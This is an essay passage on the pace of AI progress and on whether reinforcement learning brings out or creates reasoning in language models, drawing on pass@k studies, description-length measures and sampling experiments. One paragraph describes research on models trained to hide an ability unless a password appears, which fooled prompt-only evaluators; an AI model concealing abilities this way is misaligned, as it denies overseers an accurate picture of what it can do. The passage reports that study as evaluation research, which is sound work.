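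Ordinary models also began improving faster, though. Their record rose from 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year, nearly four times the rate of the previous 15 months. GPT-4.5 had a much larger pretraining run. Some ordinary models of this period also learned from the output of reasoning models, so this progress wasn't entirely independent of reasoning training. But if ordinary models had kept improving by 11 points a year, the reasoning models' lead in June 2026 would have been about 10 points instead of 18. Reasoning training may therefore explain most of the acceleration or only around half of it, depending on what one assumes would have happened without it.

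The acceleration could also be temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI companies were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points, which they can't keep doing. He also points out that the index began to rise faster at least 18 months before AI tools were good enough to speed up the researchers' own work, so AI improving AI is an unlikely cause. If he is right, the index should rise more slowly at some point, but the data of 1 September 2026 showed no clear sign of this. The reasoning record still fitted a straight line of 14 points a year.

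### The same models on other scales

o1's gain looks more modest when measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the figures that Epoch AI used, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a doubling every eight and a half months. At that pace, the horizon would have been about 23 minutes by the time of o1-preview, and o1-preview's was 22. The full o1 reached 39 minutes, about three months ahead of the trend.

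The slope did change. The horizon doubled about every 4.3 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 289 minutes in November 2025. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about three to seven months. Epoch AI's fit to the whole record gives a smaller acceleration, about 40%, starting in October 2024. Later measurements may not narrow this down much, because Globaia reports a horizon of roughly 17 hours by April 2026 and METR considers anything above 16 hours less reliable.

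o1 looks far more sudden on AIME, where it scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Even if GPT-4 had scored zero, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would have been only 8 points a year, so o1's extra 65 points came at least 7.8 years ahead of that trend. If GPT-4 could solve more than about 2% of the problems, the earlier rate was slower, and o1 passes the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

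But log-odds usually suit test scores better than percentages do. If GPT-4 had scored 5%, o1 would have come about 17 years early in percentage points but only five and a half years early in log-odds. The results would then count as a discontinuity only in percentage points.

An exam can also exaggerate a gain in general ability because its questions cover a narrow range of difficulty. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini solved 78% of the problems on an AIME-style exam but only 19% on the harder FrontierMath. A model that improves from below the exam's range of difficulty to above it will score much higher on the exam but barely higher on FrontierMath.

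ChatGPT shows the opposite pattern, with an enormous jump in use but none in ability. GPT-3.5, which the older index table dates to March 2022, scores 118.6, and the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 117.2. The intervals are wide, but the index gives no evidence of a sudden change in ability when ChatGPT came out. InstructGPT cannot be judged this way because the table has no score for plain GPT-3.

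Whether ChatGPT's 100 million users were a large discontinuity depends on how one extrapolates the growth in GPT-3's users. On a linear trend of half a million new users a year, ChatGPT reached that number almost 200 years early. But new products rarely grow linearly. If GPT-3 had begun with 1,000 users and grown exponentially to a million in two years, it would have reached 100 million in another 16 months, so ChatGPT would have been little more than a year early.

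AI Impacts had the same difficulty with warship size. It found several jumps of more than ten years when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate itself rises. Its results also depended on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a very large jump in energy per weight but no clear advance in cost-effectiveness, and penicillin produced no ten-year jump in progress against syphilis deaths.

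The capabilities index has the same problem. *General capability*, a forum post, compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. Multiplying every score by a constant would leave the number of years unchanged, because the gain and the earlier rate would both change by the same factor. But stretching only the upper part of the scale would make o1's jump bigger, and no experiment can determine how far apart scores of 130 and 140 should be.

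### Do weaker versions come first?

The dispute over sudden AI progress predates ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his essay "Takeoff Speeds" (2018) that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. He expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in a long written exchange.

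Christiano argues that if a small change would make a product ten times better, a company that wants to make money will already have made it. Big gains from small changes should therefore be rare in whatever developers are trying to improve. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Opening one would immediately raise its sales from almost nothing to millions, but a company interested in profit would have done so much earlier.

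Christiano explains the most famous counterexample, the difference between chimpanzees and humans, in the same way. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a fairly small change to their brains could produce a huge improvement in both. AI developers, by contrast, aim directly at usefulness.

Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons from each fission can cause more fissions. If every 1,000 fissions cause 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 1,001, it grows without any change in design. He accepted that something in the process is always continuous, but thought this gave people little warning of when the effects would arrive.

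Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend with little new technology. Christiano suspected that progress would look much smoother if plotted against spending, because a large team at DeepMind had taken over a problem that individual programmers used to work on. He said his view implies that improvements are easier to make where people haven't yet spent much, and he expected such opportunities to disappear as investment in AI grew.

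Both men were mainly concerned with AI powerful enough to transform the economy, so chatbots and exam scores can test only the general pattern. Christiano was also less certain than this summary may suggest. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### The precursors of ChatGPT and o1

Judged by ability, ChatGPT supports Christiano, because the model behind it was only slightly better than the latest instruction-tuned model OpenAI was already selling. But the earlier models had about a hundredth as many users, which fits Yudkowsky's description of a precursor with most of the technology and little of the effect.

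ChatGPT's history is also hard to reconcile with the idea that companies don't leave easy gains unused. OpenAI had nearly everything it needed to reach the public, yet it shelved the chatbot for a time. Christiano's reasoning assumes that a firm can recognise a tenfold improvement when it has one, but OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be popular.

o1 differed from its public precursors mainly in ability. Researchers had published chain-of-thought prompting and STaR in 2022 and step-by-step checking of solutions in 2023. But the methods that outsiders could easily apply to GPT-4o achieved little on hard problems. On AIME, voting among 64 of GPT-4o's answers produced only about 6% of o1's improvement over GPT-4o. Yudkowsky's warning about precursors holds up well on this exam.

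Christiano's point about spending also holds up. He would expect rapid gains where little has been spent, and reinforcement learning for reasoning had received very little compute. The first product, o1-preview, was also weak compared with what soon followed. By April 2025, o3 was 11 points ahead of it on the index. In the debate, he had predicted a similar pattern for programming assistants, in which the first version would arrive before it was good enough to be a very big deal and then steadily improve.

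OpenAI's training charts show that weaker versions of o1 existed, but the company had not released them. When Yudkowsky called the programming model Codex a sudden advance in 2021, he explicitly compared it with systems "previously deployed", not with prototypes inside OpenAI. By that standard, o1 was a sudden advance in mathematics, although OpenAI's researchers could watch this ability improve from one training run to the next.

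## How can elicited ability be told apart from newly taught ability?

Reasoning training may have made o1's base model reliable at mathematics it could already do occasionally, or it may have taught the model something new. If attempts are unlimited, "the model already had it" is true of every model and every ability. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 will eventually write any given 200-token solution, on average once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A language model, even an untrained one, will also eventually write it, because it gives every token at least a tiny probability.

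When answers are short, a model can get them right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one, but a correct guess isn't evidence of latent mathematical ability. An ability can therefore be called latent only relative to some limit on how it is elicited. Researchers have proposed limiting the number of attempts, the size of the change to the model, and the amount of information that training adds.

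### What a model can reach within a budget

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the term *accessible support* for the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Post-training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

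Making a behaviour more likely can have dramatic effects. If reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as InstructGPT's did, its ideal result for two answers a and b is

log( q(a) / q(b) ) = log( p₀(a) / p₀(b) ) + ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β

where p₀ is an answer's probability before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer a starts out 10,000 times less likely than a common mistake b, and β is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT. If a earns 0.1 points more reward than b, its odds improve by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the model still prefers b 98.5% of the time. If a earns 0.2 points more, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model prefers a 69% of the time. On a benchmark this would look like a sudden new ability, although training only reweighted answers that the base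 model already gave.

As with R1-Zero, training can only strengthen answers that the model produces, and some answers need a long run of unlikely steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it produces a complete solution once in 10 billion attempts. But if a checker confirms each step before the model goes on, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Li and Liu say that this kind of search, like tools and new information, can extend what a model can reach.

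Knowing the training method is therefore not enough to tell whether an ability was elicited or newly taught. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's demonstrations can teach a new ability if they contain solutions that the student would never have found. This may have happened with the small models that DeepSeek trained on its reasoning models' output. Reinforcement learning elicits an existing ability, rather than teaching a new one, if it strengthens answers that already turn up in a large sample from the base model.

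The ten-step example also shows a weakness in the definition. The solution is easy to get with the checker and out of reach without it, even though the weights are the same. The number of attempts matters too. If a correct answer turns up once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts will find it about 1% of the time and 50,000 will find it over 99% of the time. Cheaper computing could therefore change an ability from "created" to "elicited" without any change to the model.

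Li and Liu accept that the line between elicited and newly taught ability depends on the model, how answers are sampled and judged, and the budget. Their paper presents an argument without experiments and offers no single way to estimate accessible support. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) lists defining and measuring this kind of support as an open problem. The usual proxy is pass@k with a large k.

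### How small a change is enough

If a tiny change to a model's weights produces a large improvement, the change is probably too small to contain the ability, so most of the ability must have been there already. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis made much the same argument from LIMA's 1,000 training examples.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. The pattern held across several model sizes, model families and kinds of task, and for reasoning models. These parameter counts are upper limits, since fewer parameters might have been enough if they had been chosen better.

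Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a different method to make very small changes to models from the Qwen2.5 family. They replaced each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture its main directions, and P₁ to P_u are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many layers can share. After reinforcement learning on just 13 such numbers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91% on GSM8K. The size of this gain is unclear because the paper gives the model's starting score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

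Average scores across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K and AIME, are more informative. Morris and colleagues took the scores for untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study, so small differences in setup may affect the comparison.

| Model | Before training | Parameters trained | Score | Score after training all parameters | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 16 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
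| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 252 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 13 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 196 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 196 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 392 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 70% |

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to hold the methods of school algebra, so the 7-billion-parameter model must have had most of what it needed before this round of reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that the ability came from pretraining, because the model was already instruction-tuned and that earlier post-training may have supplied some of it.

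Finding a small update can also take a lot of training. On GSM8K, the model went through 7,500 problems three times and wrote four answers to each problem on every pass, or 90,000 answers in all. The 13 numbers also change weights throughout the network, so the update may still have a large effect even though it contains little information.

The pattern has several exceptions. On AIME 2024, training every parameter of the mathematics model raised its score from 13.3% to 40%, while training 100,000 parameters raised it only to 30%. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models at every scale, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned from written solutions instead of rewards, training 13 parameters brought it to only 83% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model learning from demonstrations has to absorb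 every detail of the text, including irrelevant ones, whereas a reward provides at most one bit per attempt, all of it relevant to the task.

Larger models generally needed smaller updates, as one would expect if they had more ability to bring out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a sharper divide. Models with 32 billion parameters improved substantially when researchers trained 0.03% as many parameters as in full fine-tuning, but smaller models did not benefit from training so few. Since Morris and colleagues improved a 3-billion-parameter model by training a few hundred parameters, the model size below which small updates stop working must depend on the task and the training.

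### Counting the bits that training adds

The number of trained parameters is a crude measure, because a large update may contain little useful information. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a model learns from its training labels, the correct answers to the training questions. Their method uses the model's predictions to encode these labels. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/4, encoding it takes 2 bits, and if the probability is 1/2, it takes 1 bit. The number of bits is the model's loss on that answer, calculated with base-2 logarithms.

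Imagine that Alice has the questions and answers, Bob has only the questions, and both have identical copies of the starting model. Alice sends Bob the first answer, encoded with the model's prediction. Both then train their copies on it in the same way, and she encodes the next answer with the updated model. By the end, Bob can reproduce her trained model exactly. The excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits she sent, minus the number that the final model would need for the same quantity of new answers:

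EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind.

Suppose two models each train on 500 multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start with a loss of 2.0 bits, the same as guessing, and end at 0.2 bits. A loss of 0.2 bits means giving the correct answer a probability of about 87%. The first model makes all of its improvement after one example. Encoding the correct answers with this model as it trains takes 2.0 + 499 × 0.2 = 101.8 bits. Encoding them with the final model would take 500 × 0.2 = 100 bits, so the EDL is 1.8 bits. The second model improves evenly over all 500 examples. Its average loss is about 1.1 bits, so encoding the answers takes about 550 bits and the EDL is about 450. The second model absorbed about 250 times as much information as the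 first, even though their scores were the same before and after training.

A couple of bits of information can be enough if training only has to select among abilities the model already has. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?" One example can show that the user wants the sum, but isn't enough to teach a model addition.

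If EDL per example rises as examples are added, that is also a sign of teaching. Suppose a task draws on 100 separate facts, each example reveals one at random, and knowing a fact saves 1 bit on every question about it. For a model that starts with none of the facts, Donoway and colleagues' formula gives an EDL of about 0.05 bits per example with 10 examples, 0.30 with 179 and 0.10 with 1,000. EDL per example rises at first because what the final model learned from one example helps it with few of the other questions until it knows most of the facts. For the model that needed only one example, EDL per example falls from the start, from 1.8 bits with one example to 0.18 with ten. Learning the format of the answers can distort the early part of this curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

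### Changing what a model knows beforehand

The best check on any of these measures is to use a model whose prior knowledge the researchers control. Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model. When they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, the information it needed to learn the task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and what had looked like teaching began to look like elicitation. When they shuffled the labels, the EDL dropped almost to zero, so the measure does not simply reflect training effort.

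*Bits That Count* (2026) extends this work to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Often, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Its controlled experiments linked the difference between the two patterns to what the model knew beforehand. This is stronger evidence than a small update alone, because the researchers didn't have to infer the prior knowledge from the result.

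Researchers can also hide an ability they know a model has and then try to recover it. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Prompts without the password brought out the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program. However, deliberate concealment may be harder to undo than an ordinary failure to show an ability.

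A model that already has a skill can also have a high EDL, because if the training steps are too small, it may need hundreds of examples to show the skill. New information can produce a low EDL if it takes few bits to teach, as with a random ten-digit telephone number, which contains only about 33 bits. The number of bits is hard to interpret without knowing how many a model lacking the ability would need, which is why the experiments with prior teaching are so useful.

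Donoway and colleagues' analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet measure how much R1-Zero absorbed from reinforcement learning. It could in principle apply to the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on written solutions.

### New combinations of old skills

Much of mathematics and programming consists of familiar steps in a new order, and for such problems the criteria can lead to opposite conclusions. If training raises the model's success rate on each step of the ten-step problem from 10% to 90%, complete solutions go from one in 10 billion attempts to about one in three. Yet the model could already do every step some of the time before training.

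By Li and Liu's definition, training has created an ability if the budget covers only ordinary sampling, because no realistic number of attempts would have produced a solution before. Donoway and colleagues call it elicitation when a model already knows the components of a task and gets better at using them. The EDL could also be low. A correct solution would take about 33 bits to encode before training and 1.5 afterwards, so the EDL would be about 32 bits if one worked solution were enough to fix every step. Users would gain solutions they could not obtain before, even though the base model could already do each step.

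## Did reinforcement learning bring out reasoning or create it?

Researchers usually test whether reinforcement learning gave a reasoning model new abilities by letting its base model attempt each problem hundreds of times and checking whether any attempt succeeds.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for that problem

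pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B. The base model has a 2% chance on each, while the trained model nearly always solves A and never solves B.

| Model | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

On a single attempt, the trained model does more than 20 times as well as the base model. The base model overtakes it at 35 attempts, and at 256 it almost always solves both problems. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants one good answer, because 256 attempts are of little use without a way to tell which is right. But the base model could already solve everything the trained model can, so on this test training only made one existing ability reliable and eliminated the other.

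Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%. If k equals n, a single correct answer counts as a full success, which makes the right-hand end of a pass@k curve sensitive to luck.

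### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for a range of open models. For the mathematics tests, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the trained versions came from a public project that had applied GRPO to problems from GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correct answers. They gave each base model the same prompt as its trained version, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks.

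The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the base models passed them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models from other projects, known for strong results on AIME 2024, started nearly 30 points ahead and also lost their lead as k grew. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

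The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, another starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on other problems from that set and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. The table shows percentages.

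| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 150, the model had made most of its gain on single attempts, while its pass@256 had hardly changed. Pass@256 clearly fell only later in training. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, so the drop in pass@256 may be partly ordinary overfitting. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test slightly above the base model's.

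An independent test had a similar result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, drew 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and from a version they had trained with GRPO. The trained model scored 8 to 10 points higher up to k = 64, but at k = 256 the two were about level, at 61.4% and 61.6%. At this size, the base model therefore seems to catch up reliably, while whether it overtakes the trained model depends more on the training.

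### Lucky guesses

With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it had solved seven, and they judged the reasoning sound for five, unsound for one and unclear for one. They also removed AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. In programming, a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests, so guessing is unlikely to explain the similar results there.

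People checking a model's reasoning can still miss a lucky answer. Yue and colleagues present two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. One is for a problem about a town whose 900 residents own various combinations of four things. The model uses a valid formula but makes two arithmetic mistakes. It adds the sizes of the four groups and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel out, giving the right answer, 73. The base model could evidently produce a valid method for this problem, but it got the answer partly by chance.

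Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the base model's own most likely solutions, which suggests that training favoured reasoning the base model was already likely to produce. They checked only two AIME problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

The same method gave a different result for a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written with DeepSeek's reasoning models. This version scored well above its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore reveal an ability that training has added, at least when the training data contains solutions from a much more capable teacher, and it doesn't automatically favour base models.

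### Sampling the likeliest solutions

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's likely solutions likelier, it should be possible to do that directly, without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to draw answers from the *power distribution*, in which the probability of a whole answer x is proportional to

p(x)^α

where p(x) is its probability under the base model. They set α to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

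A simpler method, low-temperature sampling, raises the probability of each next token to a power instead. This can favor an opening that leads only to less likely solutions. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of producing one solution that starts with opening A, and a 30% chance of producing each of two solutions that start with opening B. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling produces opening B about 84% of the time, because its two solutions have a combined probability of 60%. The power distribution produces opening A about 61% of the time, because the most likely single solution starts with it.

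Nobody can calculate the power distribution exactly, since that would mean adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random earlier position and has the model rewrite everything after it.
3. It compares the two versions. The likelier the new one is under the base model, the better its chance of replacing the old one.
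4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

The program has no access to the correct answer and doesn't change the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO version was trained on MATH problems. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
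| Base model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and low temperature alone recovered 67%. Much of the apparent effect of training therefore came from the base model's tendency to sample unlikely words. Power sampling also kept answers varied, and its pass@k was better than the trained model's for k above 1. It generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It also beat the GRPO model on HumanEval, but this is less impressive because that model was trained only on mathematics.

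Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that Karan and Du's method and its faster successors don't get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. The gains have a simpler explanation than the theory, because these methods search for likely text and keep the most likely text they find. Talwar and colleagues imitated this with a crude procedure that writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most likely. With a Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for one of the faster samplers and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

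Training models to match the power distribution much more closely helped an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but the untuned one collapsed into very short answers, because a short text usually has a higher probability than a long one. The power distribution is therefore a poor description of good reasoning. But this doesn't undermine the argument for latent ability, since even the crude procedure uses only the base model's own probabilities.

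Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, using AIME problems and limiting every method to 8,192 tokens. Their reinforcement learning raised the Qwen3 model's average accuracy over 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 exam, power sampling scored 9.6%, ordinary sampling 10.0% and the trained model 23.1%. Power sampling did better on the 2025 exam, at 13.8%, but so did always choosing the most likely token, at 13.3%. More than a fifth of the power-sampled answers stopped without a final result, often because the model had begun to repeat itself.

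Even on MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's result comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature. When Karan and Du's low-temperature score is used as the baseline, the share of the gain recovered in their experiment falls from 87% to 61%. The models and the training also differed. Together, the experiments suggest that a base model's own probabilities are a good guide on problems it can often solve but a poor one on problems it rarely solves.

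### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then used the trained model to change some of the tokens in the base model's answers. Both models read the same text at every step. When they agreed on the most likely next token, the base model continued as usual. When they disagreed, it had to use the trained model's choice. They disagreed at about 4% of positions, and accuracy rose to 18.4%. That increase was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

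The trained model began its answers with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with that word and then continue unaided, it scored 13.2%, recovering 35% of the gain. The exact share is uncertain, because starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's own score varied by about two points between runs. Since the word contains no mathematics, any help it gives must come from steering the model towards a kind of text in which it reasons better.

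The later replacements added another 5.2 points, and the researchers couldn't reproduce them with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at set places cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model's particular choices still mattered, since the base model scored 14.7% when it had to use its own most likely token at the points of disagreement instead.

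The base model wrote 96% of the text, which is good evidence that it can carry out most of the work in a solution. It is weaker evidence that the base model already had the ability to solve the problem. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% amounts to roughly 250 interventions in each. Even if each intervention were only a yes-or-no choice, together they could carry 250 bits, while an AIME answer takes only 10 bits to specify. Borrowing 4% of the tokens from a much stronger, unrelated model might also help, but we wouldn't attribute that gain to the base model's latent ability.

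Training may nevertheless have added little. The trained model may have learned a general rule for when to check a step or change course, and applied it 250 times. Morris and colleagues succeeded in training only 13 parameters, which suggests that such a rule can be compact. On this view, the base model already had the mathematical skills, and reinforcement learning gave it the judgement to use them well.

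The combination of models also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than either model alone. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. A trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate what it has learned, because the model gives less varied answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of this proves that reinforcement learning created solutions the base model couldn't reach.

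### Building long solutions from short steps

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create reasoning comes from artificial tasks, where researchers control what a model practises. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses four invented systems of symbols, each with its own rules of calculation, so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one system, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base seven, and a model has to combine moves along a line. "FWD(ad)" means 3 steps forward and "BACK(ef)" means 33 steps back, so together they make 30 steps back, or "BACK(ec)".

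Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 problems, each with a single calculation. The 800 test problems required two to five calculations in a row. Before training, the models failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, they solved 22.6% of those problems at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%.

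This is because success rates on single steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), while one that gets each step right 70% of the time completes them about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). As expected, a model's success on a long problem was closely related to the product of its success rates on the individual steps (correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96).

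Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define capability by whether a model can solve a whole problem in practice. Their example also shows how much the result depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate per attempt has a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts and 92% within 1,024, the largest number Yue and colleagues used. The two studies could therefore disagree about whether the base model can solve the same problem.

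This objection matters less for longer chains of reasoning, where the base model's chance of a complete solution can fall to one in billions. Even if reinforcement learning only improved steps the base model could already do, it could therefore make many long problems solvable in practice for the first time.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2025 paper by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, studied whether a model can learn to combine skills. The researchers taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model could then handle combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Training the model to imitate solutions to the same problems did not have these effects, so the gain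 didn't come simply from seeing the material.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models on the kind of mathematics that base models already handle fairly well. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mixture that included programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k and solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. Gains at large k were greatest on tasks where the starting model was weak. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment compares two stages of post-training and can't show what came from pretraining.

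The December 2025 study *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* controlled pretraining by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so its researchers knew which operations and settings each model had seen. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems used for reinforcement learning were difficult for the model but not out of reach. It could carry a skill over to a new setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that setting.

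These conditions help reconcile the conflicting results. When a model trains on problems it can already solve, it mostly becomes more reliable at them. If it never solves a problem, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, because every attempt gets the same reward. New ability should come mainly from the problems in between, and from moving on to harder ones as the model improves.

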